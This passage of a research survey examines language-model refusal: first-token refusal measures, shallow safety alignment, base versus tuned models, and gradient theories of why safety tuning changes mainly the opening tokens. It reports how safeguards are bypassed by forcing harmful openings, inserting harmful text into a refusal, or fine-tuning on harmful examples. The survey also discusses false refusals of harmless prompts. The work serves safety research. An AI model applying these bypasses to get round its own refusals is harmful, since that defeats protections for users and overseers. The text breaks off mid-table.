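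Other answers are hard to classify even when a judge reads them in full. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a language model to label 7,376 answers according to set rules. An answer that gives a warning and then the harmful content counts as compliance. One that stays on topic but leaves out anything usable counts as a refusal, although it may open like a helpful answer. A reply that asks for missing information after a harmless but incomplete prompt counts as neither. First-token measures are likely to confuse these replies with refusals, since *Do Stop Me Now* found that prompts such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese", with no sentence attached, lay close to the harmful requests in its first-token data.

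### Why the refusal rate matters

How far a researcher can trust a refusal token also depends on how common refusals are. Suppose a token opens 95% of refusals and 3% of compliant answers. If r is the share of answers that are refusals, the chance that an answer with this token is a refusal is

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{token}) = \frac{0.95\,r}{0.95\,r + 0.03\,(1-r)}$$

For 10,000 answers, these invented rates give the following results:

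| Refusals | Refusals with the token | Compliant answers with the token | Chance that the token signals a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 150 | 97% |
| 500 | 475 | 285 | 62.5% |
| 9,500 | 9,025 | 15 | 99.8% |

The first token distinguishes refusals from compliant answers equally well in every row. But when only 5% of answers are refusals, there are so many compliant answers that wrongly flagging even 3% of them produces many false alarms. This applies to tests of false refusal, where most prompts are harmless.

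The last row resembles a test with plain harmful requests, nearly all of which the model refuses. In this row, answers that begin with the refusal token are almost always refusals, but so are about half of the answers without it (475 of 960). A researcher who counted all 960 as compliance would report a compliance rate of 9.6% when the true rate is 5%.

The WMDP counts show the same effect with real answers. About 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were refusals, and about 87% of its answers that began with "I" were refusals. Qwen3-8B refused only 1.3% of the time, so the corresponding figure was about 60%, even though its refusal tokens opened a smaller share of compliant answers than "I" did for Llama.

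### When the proxy can be trusted

The first token is a good guide to whether the full answer will be a refusal when a chat model receives plain harmful requests in its usual template, at a low temperature, and researchers already know how the model words its refusals. It is safer to use the first token to compare conditions than to count refusals. For example, Kumar and Ahuja used it to rank three methods of restoring refusal, and the same method came first when they judged full answers from 50 Llama-3.1-8B samples.

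Counting refusals requires checking full answers from the same model, with the same type of prompt and decoding settings. The sample has to be fairly large, since 45 matches out of 50 in the human check of the judge panel gave a wide 95% confidence interval, from 79% to 96%. Where refusals are rare, a random sample also contains too few of them. At Qwen3-8B's rate on WMDP, 1,000 answers would include about 13. It is more efficient to label one batch of answers that begin with the refusal token and another batch that do not, then weight the results by how common each kind of opening is.

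Researchers need to read the full response when a jailbreak dictates the format of the answer or asks for several replies, or when a model has been trained to refuse partway through an answer. For models that write out their reasoning first, often beginning with "Okay", researchers need to measure refusal at the start of the final answer. A first-token measure can't show whether a compliant answer contains anything harmful.

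## Models compared before and after safety tuning

The developers of many open chat models also publish the base model, so researchers can give both the same harmful request and compare their predictions. The predictions differ most at the start of the answer. Base models refuse many harmful requests without any safety tuning, so it is unclear how much of a chat model's refusal comes from that tuning.

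### Where the predictions change

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions, the two models whose refusals open with a stock phrase more than 96% of the time. They wanted to know how far the models in each pair differ at every position in a harmful answer, including positions the chat model seldom reaches because it refuses first. They therefore had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, write harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. At each position k in these answers, they computed the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model:

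$$D_k = D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here x is the request and y_{<k} is the part of the harmful answer before position k. At k = 1, the models predict the first token from the request alone. At k = 20, they predict the next token from the request and the first 19 tokens of the harmful answer.

For both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model's predictions are close to the base model's.

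The early peak doesn't prove that the change is about safety, because other kinds of training can also produce one. Learning to chat could do so, and training on mathematics does. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared the base models Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with versions trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Along the trained models' own answers, the divergence peaked within the first two positions and then stayed small.

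Low divergence later in the answer shows only that the two models make similar predictions on average. The chat model could still stop answering and refuse at a few positions, and researchers have to let it continue the answer to find out whether it does.

### Forcing harmful and refusing openings

Qi and colleagues started the chat models' responses with the first k tokens of a harmful answer and sampled the rest. The attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as k increased.

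The experiment measures what a chat model does after a harmful opening, but not how likely the model is to produce that opening itself. ASR may have risen because each extra token took the model further past the point where it normally refuses, or because each one gave it more of the harmful answer to build on. Some answers were not harmful. The model may have returned to a refusal in some of these, which would mean that the tuning had some effect beyond the opening, while others may just have been useless.

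Qi and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, in which they forced the base models to begin with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that ended in a harmful answer:

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
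| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

The chat models' rate of harmful answers was 0% in all of these conditions, except that Gemma's was 2.1% with no forced opening. Gemma's base model with the best opening therefore produced harmful answers less often than its chat model did with no forced opening.

A base model can do this because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" in ordinary text seldom go on to do what they were asked. Longer openings probably worked better because shorter ones leave more room for other continuations. For example, "I apologize" could begin an apology for a delay, followed by a full answer.

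Every request in this test was harmful, so refusing was always the right response, and the researchers made that choice for the model. The results show that a base model can continue a refusal, but they don't show that it can determine when to start one.

Refusals from Llama-2 and the first Gemma models are also unusually uniform in wording. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) counted the most common five-token openings in newer chat models' safe responses to 2,000 harmful prompts. For Llama-3.1, the top ten all began with "I can't" and together covered 1,119 responses. Mistral's most common opening, "It's important to note that", appeared only 192 times. Many helpful answers also begin with that phrase, so starting a base model's response with it would probably be much less likely to make the model refuse than starting with "I cannot".

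### The logit gap before and after tuning

Li and Liu made a similar comparison on newer and smaller models, using only the first token. They put all the AdvBench prompts into the chat template, ran the base and tuned versions of each model on them, and computed the logit gap using the same word lists for both.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, tuned | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | +5.0 |
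| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | +11.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | +11.6 |

After tuning, the gap was wider on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model, so a few extreme cases can't account for the averages. An increase of 5.0 in the gap multiplies the ratio of the top refusal token's probability to the top affirmative token's by about 150, and an increase of 11.4 multiplies it by about 90,000.

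The change also affected what the models wrote. Under greedy decoding, the tuned models began their answers with a token on Li and Liu's refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of the prompts. Most of the remaining answers began with longer preambles such as "I'm sorry, but".

The base readings are less certain than the tuned ones because a base model may not have been trained on the chat template. When Gemma 2 9B's base model receives Gemma's template, it mostly repeats the instruction or produces nonsense. If the 2-billion-parameter version does the same, its gap of 2.4 is between two tokens that would rarely begin its answers. The comparison also covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the change is specific to them.

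Two of the three base models already had a positive median gap. A positive gap doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal, but it is consistent with how base models behave when they write full answers.

### Base models already refuse

Under greedy decoding, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refuse an average of 48% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, while their chat counterparts (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1) refuse 90%. Both groups refuse 3% of harmless requests. These figures come from a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", so they may miss refusals worded differently.

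Together, the 3% and 48% figures show that base models already respond differently to harmful and harmless requests rather than refusing at random. The forced-opening experiment couldn't test this.

The refusal rate varies widely between base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and counted answers that opened with a refusal phrase:

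| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 99% | 1% |
| Instruct (Meta's chat model) | 98% | 0% |

In this test, supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce near-total refusal, without reinforcement learning.

The prompt format also strongly affects how often base models refuse, since they continue whatever kind of text the prompt resembles. A base model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt format. Pythia 12B, an older and larger base model, refuses 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labels the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also includes an introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refuses all of them, although often by claiming that it doesn't understand or can't help.

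### Chat text in the pretraining data

One explanation for these refusals is that the base models' training data already included chatbot conversations. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its answers, including refusals, spread across the web. Developers now also add instruction data before the stage they call post-training. Alibaba did so for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, and used earlier Qwen models to generate some of the pretraining text.

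The best-documented case is Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a second stage of base-model training, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens, of which 1.1% are conversations from the fine-tuning data for an earlier project, Tülu 3. The developers removed the chat control tokens and separated the messages with blank lines. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts in that fine-tuning data, or about 12%, concern safety or requests that a model should decline. Some of these are harmless prompts included for contrast, but the Olmo 3 base model was very probably trained on refusals during midtraining.

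Wang and colleagues found refusals directly in Olmo 3's base training data, collecting 1,800 documents that contain a paragraph beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Some of these paragraphs could be ordinary human apologies, but "As an AI" almost certainly comes from a chatbot or an imitation of one.

Training experiments confirm that pretraining text can make a base model safer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to the pretraining text of its own models and tested them before any fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell from 9.89% to 2.92% with one version of the method and 1.01% with another. The test counted harmful answers, not refusals, so it doesn't show that the models learned to say "I cannot".

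However, chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. The web data for LLaMA 1 7B predate ChatGPT, yet its base model refuses about half of the harmful requests. Pythia's training data are older still. People also turn down requests online, often because they don't know the answer, and a base model can learn to refuse from those examples.

The wording of the refusals suggests that chatbot text contributes to them. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B often refuse in much the same words as their chat versions. LLaMA 1 7B's refusals tend to be short and blunt, whereas Vicuna's explain moral objections at length. Chatbot text probably explains the familiar phrasing in newer base models and some of their refusals, but not why base models refuse at all. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than Gemma 2, which could explain part of the difference.

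### How an opening changes what Olmo refuses

Wang and colleagues also tested how much a base model's refusals depend on how its answers begin. They gave the Olmo-3-7B base model the safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest, with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of a chat template. For each condition, they sampled eight answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. WildGuard, a model trained to detect refusals and harmful content, graded the answers.

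| Forced opening | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay," after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

Without a forced opening, Olmo refuses unsafe prompts at ten times the rate of safe ones. This difference nearly disappears when its response is forced to begin with "I'm sorry", because the model then usually refuses even harmless requests, such as how to stop a Python process.

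Putting a full stop and a blank line before "Okay," instead of a space more than doubles the refusal rate for unsafe prompts and almost eliminates harmful answers. The comma makes practically no difference. Without it, the refusal rate after the blank line is still 81.9%.

The likely reason is that "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (machine-written examples of thinking through a problem) in Olmo's midtraining data. After the blank line, the model tended to write out reasoning about the request before answering it. In one example, it described the request as "a serious and illegal question" and then declined. After the space, it often answered immediately. Answers averaged about 600 tokens after the blank line and 140 after the space.

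Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activations with those that Olmo's training documents produce, and the results fit this explanation. At the end of the version with the blank line, all of the closest matches were reasoning traces. For the version with the space, only 25% were, and the share soon fell to 4%.

A separate experiment showed that an opening word can get its effect from the training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the midtraining data and retrained the model. When they forced it to begin with "Chicken" after a full stop and a blank line, it answered 37.2% of questions on a maths test correctly, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. They did not repeat this for refusal, so the cause of the "Okay" effect on safety is less certain.

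"Sure" and "I'm sorry" work much the same way in the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B as in Olmo. But "Okay" after a blank line, which makes Olmo refuse more unsafe requests, makes these Qwen models refuse fewer. Phrases that openly agree or decline seem to have similar effects across these models, while the effect of a neutral word depends on the model's training data.

Measures that rely on a list of refusal tokens can miss refusals. In Olmo's most selective condition, the first token is a full stop with a blank line, which would not be on any ordinary refusal list, so a researcher who looked only for "I" or "Sorry" would miss most of these refusals.

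### New behaviour or a more likely opening

The probability of a particular refusal is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = P(\text{opening} \mid x) \times P(\text{rest} \mid x, \text{opening})$$

If safety tuning creates the ability to refuse, the base model should be poor at continuing a response that opens with a refusal, and tuning should greatly change the second factor. If tuning mainly makes use of an ability the base model already has, most of the change should be in the first factor.

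Results from Qi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of safety tuning's effect comes from the opening words of a response. Gemma-7B's chat version nearly always opens with "I am unable". Forcing the base model to start with those words reduces harmful answers from 85.4% to 3.9%, compared with 2.1% after full tuning, so the opening alone produces about 98% of the reduction. For Llama-2-7B, "I cannot" produces 76% of the reduction, "I apologize" 79%, and the longer "I cannot fulfill" 92%. Much of the remaining reduction for Llama-2 may therefore depend on the next token or two.

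The opening probabilities in the base Olmo model also suggest that refusal is available before tuning. On harmful prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the model's three most probable openings were "I", "Sure" and "I'm", and "I'm sorry" ranked sixth. On harmless prompts, the apology was not among the top 20. Tuning would only need to make the apology a more frequent opening when a request is harmful.

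If tuning raised the probability of "I'm sorry" for every prompt, the model would refuse harmless requests too, as Olmo did when its responses were forced to begin with an apology. After tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused at least 98% of harmful prompts, up from 21%, with no increase in refusals of harmless ones. Tuning must therefore make the opening of a response depend much more reliably on the content of the request.

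Comparisons of the models' internal activations give less consistent results. These comparisons use the refusal direction, a direction in the activations whose strength tracks and influences refusal. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the chat model's refusal direction from the base model's activations almost eliminates the base model's refusals, which suggests that the base and chat versions share at least part of a refusal mechanism. The same intervention has little effect on the LLaMA 1 7B base model.

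A base model's refusal direction transfers poorly to its instruction-tuned version. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that removing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction instead left them at 95%. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that three training methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and that the resulting directions differed between methods.

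These results show that tuning changes the internal representation of refusal, but they are weaker evidence that it builds a new mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the base model's refusal direction lowered the base model's own refusals only from 21% to 17%. Because that direction captures so little of the base model's refusal, it can't be used to learn much about what the tuned model inherited.

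For recent small models, evidence from written answers suggests that tuning mostly makes refusal openings that the base model could already continue more likely, and ties them more closely to harmful requests. The evidence that tuning created refusal is stronger for LLaMA 1 7B, whose base and chat versions differ in both wording and response to the intervention. Every comparison here also includes the effects of learning to chat, so testing either view properly would require a third model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

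## Why training acts mostly on the opening tokens

A base model that can already continue "I cannot" as a refusal has little to learn beyond the opening. That makes shallow safety alignment possible, but it doesn't explain why training changes later positions so little when example answers can run to hundreds of tokens. Proposed explanations include gaps in the training data and the way corrections from the loss or reward are distributed across an answer.

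### Gaps in the training data

Qi and colleagues argue that current safety tuning doesn't account for how far into a response its effects reach. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally begin an answer with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for how it would continue after one.

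Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partly tuned model begins to comply in 1 of every 1,000 answers to harmful requests, and that training samples 50,000 answers. Only about 50 of them show what the model does after it begins to comply. The other 49,950 or so reinforce the refusal opening, which makes compliant openings even rarer.

The argument fits DPO less well. The rejected answer to a harmful request is often complete and harmful, so training also lowers the probability of tokens well past the opening. But lowering those probabilities doesn't teach the model how to return to a refusal.

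The argument also doesn't cover the later tokens of refusals, which supervised fine-tuning trains on. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat. If it were a training example, each token would add a term to the loss. How much the later terms change the model depends on their gradients.

### The gradient at a single token

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when a number in the model changes, and training moves each number a small step against it. For a token c in the example answer, the softmax formula gives the loss

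$$L = -\ln p_c = -z_c + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

Training therefore raises the logit of the example token in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same form for every position in a longer answer.

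These are the values for three tokens of an example refusal, with invented base-model probabilities:

| Token in the refusal | Probability | Loss | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.02 | 3.91 | −0.98 |
| Later token with several possible wordings | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Later token that is nearly certain | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The gradient on the first token is about 20 times the gradient on the nearly certain token. This difference disappears once training raises the first token's probability to 0.95, where its gradient is also −0.05.

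The same rule appears in reinforcement learning. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. They proved that, at every layer, the size of the gradient from a single sampled token lies between two multiples of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. When they trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, the measured gradients were roughly proportional to 1 − p.

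A token's probability can change even when its own gradient is small, because all positions share the same weights. When Yang and colleagues updated the model only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of the most likely tokens changed more than when the update used only those most likely tokens.

The rule has another limit. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on maths with GRPO, unlikely tokens dominated the gradient only while the training answers came from a nearly current version of the model. With answers from older versions, likely tokens dominated because GRPO's clipping, which blocks updates that would move a token's probability too far, removed most of the unlikely tokens' contribution.

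Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on one prompt also changes its predictions for others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies a standard decomposition of this effect to the first token alone. The effect depends on the model's error on the trained prompt and on how similarly the network processes the two prompts. Training that raises the probability of "I" after a harmful request therefore also raises it after harmless requests that the model processes similarly, which is one way false refusals arise.

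The most direct measurement for safety behaviour comes from training a model to stop refusing. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and recorded the loss and gradient at each position. Both were much larger at the first few tokens, where the harmful answer conflicted with the model's usual refusal. Six updates raised the ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%. The result supports the gradient rule, but a base model learning to refuse starts from different probabilities. If it already gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.2, the initial gradient is −0.8 instead of −0.98.

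### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, build a theorem on the fact that confident predictions are hard to move. By their definition, a base model has autoregressive consistency on a dataset if, for every answer in it and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that at all later positions

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \varepsilon$$

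Lyu and colleagues assume that after some token position t_c, the model is almost certain of each next token, both in the refusals and in the harmful answers in safety-tuning data. Because real answers are finite, this assumption is useful only if t_c comes early.

The theorem follows in four steps:

1. The softmax Jacobian is the table of how much each token's probability changes when each logit changes. Its entries are p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere, so they are all small when one token has nearly all the probability. Lyu and colleagues prove that their squares sum to less than 2ε.
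2. If the logits' sensitivity to the model's weights never exceeds a constant C, the gradient of the probabilities at a later position is below C√(2ε).
3. In supervised fine-tuning, dividing by the token's probability gives the gradient of its loss, which is below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). In DPO the same limit applies to each later token of both the preferred and the rejected answer, multiplied by a constant β and a weight between 0 and 1.
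4. One small update barely changes the later predictions, so the condition still holds with a slightly larger ε and the argument repeats. After a fixed number of small updates, the later predictions are still within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

The last step requires a low enough learning rate, but small enough updates would keep the predictions close to the base model's at every position, including the first. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds at the opening, so it explains only why later positions resist change.

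DPO multiplies the gradient of every token in a pair of answers by the same weight, which starts at 0.5 and falls as the model learns to separate the two answers. Suppose training raises the probability of the refusal's first token from 0.02 to 0.9, lowers that of the harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, and changes nothing else. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.27, so learning the opening tokens weakens the signal for the rest of both answers. The theorem doesn't use this effect.

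### How certain are the later tokens?

To test their assumption, Lyu and colleagues ran the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The theorem requires values near 1, but they consider values around 0.5 already high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible. They present the measurement as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

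At a probability of 0.5, the gradient on the token's logit is −0.5, only about half that of a first token with a probability of 0.02. The limit in step 3 also becomes uninformative. The gradient from one token can never exceed √2 times C, or about 1.41C, even for a token with a probability of zero. The two p formulas above give a tighter limit of √2(1 − p)C:

| Probability of the later token | Limit from the theorem | Tighter limit |
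|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.33C | 0.07C |
| 0.75 | 0.94C | 0.35C |
| 0.62 | 1.41C | 0.54C |
| 0.50 | 2.00C | 0.71C |

Below a probability of about 0.62, the theorem's limit is higher than the largest possible gradient, so it doesn't constrain the gradient. The tighter limit still allows a larger gradient on the opening tokens than on later ones, but only by a factor of about two at a probability of 0.5.

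There are also many more later tokens than opening ones. In a 325-token refusal, the gradients of the 324 later tokens add up to 16.2 if each is 0.05, and to 162 if each is 0.5, compared with 0.98 for the first token. These sums overstate the later tokens' influence, because the gradients come from different predictions and partly cancel. Still, a larger gradient per token doesn't by itself mean that the opening dominates training.

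The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that training has little effect on later tokens that are nearly certain. In ordinary prose, training affects an unlikely opening more than a typical later token, but the difference is too small to explain on its own why later predictions stay so close to the base model's.

A stronger argument is that much of the gradient at later tokens affects wording, not safety. After writing "I can't", a model might give "help" and "assist" a probability of 0.5 each. Either word continues the refusal, so training on "help" produces a sizeable gradient without making the answer safer. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a measure better suited to this distinction, the total probability the model gives to safe answers. A measure like this could be close to 1 even when the probability of the next word is split between "help" and "assist".

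Lyu and colleagues also tested whether models follow the most recent text. They placed a harmful passage partway through a refusal and let Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it continue. The attack success rate was above 75% for both, so a model that starts by refusing may not keep refusing if someone else can insert text into its answer. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so some of the successful attacks may have produced harmless or incoherent text.

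### Where the reward depends on the next token

A gradient analysis of RLHF reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that later tokens are nearly certain. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that minimises the expected harm of an answer plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let h_t be the harm to expect, on average, after the first t tokens. The gradient of expected harm at position t is then

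$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

The covariance is large when the choice of the next token makes a big difference to the expected harm. If the model has only two options, a refusal token with probability p and a compliance token, the push on the refusal token's logit has the size

$$p(1-p)\,(h_{\text{comply}} - h_{\text{refuse}})$$

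If "Sure" and "I" are equally likely, and the expected harm is 0.90 after "Sure" and 0.02 after "I", the push is 0.22. If the model is in the middle of a refusal and the expected harm is 0.01 whichever word comes next, the push is zero, even if many words are about equally likely.

The example also shows how reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning when refusals are rare. At a refusal probability of 0.02, the reinforcement learning push is only 0.017, because the model seldom samples the refusal and so seldom receives a reward for it. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the refusal in every training example and pushes hardest when refusals are rare. This is compatible with the rule from Yang and colleagues, which applies to a token once the model has sampled it.

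Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which the rest of an answer can no longer affect its harm score, and proves that the gradient of expected harm is zero beyond it. Real models have no sharp boundary, because softmax gives every token some probability and a few continuations of "I cannot" could still be harmful. For these cases, Young proves that the gradient at a given position is at most proportional to the square root of the "harm information" there, which is how much the next token changes the expected harm, measured as an average variance.

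The gradient is an average over answers that the model itself generates. If the model almost never produces a harmful opening, the token after such an opening adds almost nothing to the gradient, even though it could matter a great deal because the model might still switch to a refusal. This is a mathematical form of the RLHF argument by Qi and colleagues.

Later positions may not stay unchanged as predicted, because the model uses the same weights at every position. Young shows that training on the opening can shift later token probabilities, but that beyond the horizon these shifts are uncorrelated with expected harm, so a high KL divergence late in an answer would not prove that safety tuning had made the model safer there. To test for this, Young proposes also comparing how likely the base and tuned models are to return to a refusal after harmful openings of different lengths.

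The paper contains no experiments, and it treats the harm score as fixed and known. In practice, developers estimate this score with a reward model trained on limited data, and the model's errors could create gradients at later positions or remove useful ones.

### Incomplete learning at later positions

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (also published at AAAI 2026) that later positions are under-trained for two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they argue dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence all later predictions, so the loss at many positions contributes to training the early ones.

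Neither reason is fully convincing for today's models. The loss at each position passes back through the same number of layers, so the path is no longer for later tokens than for the first. Later losses also train the internal activations at earlier positions, but they do so to help predict the later tokens, which need not make the first token a refusal. Bach and colleagues define a gradient magnitude for each position, but their evidence concerns the models' predictions.

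They look for unfinished learning by identifying base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the base model considers more likely than the tuned model does. They compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests with forced openings and on harmless instructions:

| Position in the answer | Base-favoured tokens, harmful | Base-favoured tokens, harmless |
|---|---|---|
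| First three | 45 | 30 |
| Sixteenth onwards | 35 | 25 |

In a related measurement on harmful requests, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later on.

The counts are weak evidence of incomplete learning. When two probability distributions differ, each gives some tokens a higher probability than the other does, because both must add up to 1. The counts are highest at the start, where Bach and colleagues believe training changed the model most. They attribute the high counts to competition between the base model's preferences and the new ones, but the counts could equally reflect how much the predictions changed. Part of the difference may not come from tuning, since the two models belong to different Llama releases.

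The most common base-favoured tokens are line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and similar formatting, not harmful words. Bach and colleagues found this pattern in two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They infer that safety tuning changes style as well as content, though ordinary chat training would have the same effect.

Their best evidence that these tokens matter comes from an experiment without retraining, in which they lowered the logits of base-favoured tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each step. With a four-token forced opening, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. But the intervention raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, several times what tuning had produced. The experiment therefore shows that exaggerating the difference between the two models restores refusal, but not that weak gradients had left the difference too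 small.

### Where the explanations differ

All of these accounts predict large changes at the opening and smaller ones later, so a falling KL curve can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when the decisive token comes late. If the problem is distance from the start, as Bach and colleagues argue, a late token should be hard to train. Lyu and colleagues' account implies that the gradient is strong wherever the right token is unlikely, while Young's implies that it is strong wherever the choice of token affects harm.

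*ShallowDefend* (2026) comes close to such a test. It trains a model to write an assessment before committing to a decision. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. This pattern favours the two accounts in which the location of the decision matters more than distance from the start, but it can't distinguish between them, because a decision token can be both hard to predict and important for harm.

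A better test would use later tokens that are hard to predict but irrelevant to safety, such as the choice between "help" and "assist". Supervised fine-tuning should change the model's predictions for these tokens, while a reward based only on harm should not, apart from side effects of shared weights. Released chat models are of limited use for this test because developers usually train them with both methods.

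The accounts also differ on what longer training would do. Young's theorem implies that more of the same RLHF would add no safety signal beyond the harm horizon. Lyu and colleagues' theorem allows small changes at later positions to build up over many updates. Bach and colleagues consider the learning unfinished, so extra signal at later positions should complete it. All three papers propose training changes that would provide that signal.

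### Whether model size matters

Model size doesn't appear in any of these formulas, but it could affect the gradients indirectly through the probabilities. Larger base models generally predict text better, so they may be more certain of the later tokens of a refusal and have smaller gradients there. By that reasoning, safety tuning would affect later tokens somewhat more in smaller models. But Lyu and colleagues measured later-token probabilities only at 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their data can't show whether the same holds at 0.5 or 2 billion.

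Li and Liu offer a heuristic explanation of why RLHF widens the logit gap. Each logit is a linear function of the model's final activations, so rewarding refusals pushes the output weights for refusal and affirmative tokens apart. They say that the argument is not a proof and does not predict the size of the change. It therefore can't explain why the gap grew much less in their smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, than in the 1- and 2-billion-parameter models.

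When Bach and colleagues forced longer harmful openings, the attack success rate was 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96.1% for Qwen3-8B. These models all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so size can't account for such large differences. The developers' training data and methods are more likely causes, but the gradient formulas can't predict their effect without measurements from each model.

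## Training experiments that change the safety data

Researchers can find which part of the safety data produces a refusal habit by training the same base model several times and changing only the safety examples. Comparing released chat models can't isolate the cause because they differ in too many other ways. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied the sentence that declines the request and found that this sentence causes many false refusals.

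### Moving or removing the refusal sentence

Kim and Kim fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. The refusals came from a public dataset in which about 89% of the answers start with a sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by reasons. A larger model rewrote the 256 refusals so that this sentence came first, in the middle or last. Another version kept only the refusal sentence, and a fifth kept only the reasons. In the reasons-only version, the answer to a question about counterfeiting starts by explaining that counterfeiting is illegal and never says that the model declines.

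The table gives the percentage of harmless but alarming XSTest prompts that each model answered under greedy decoding:

| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
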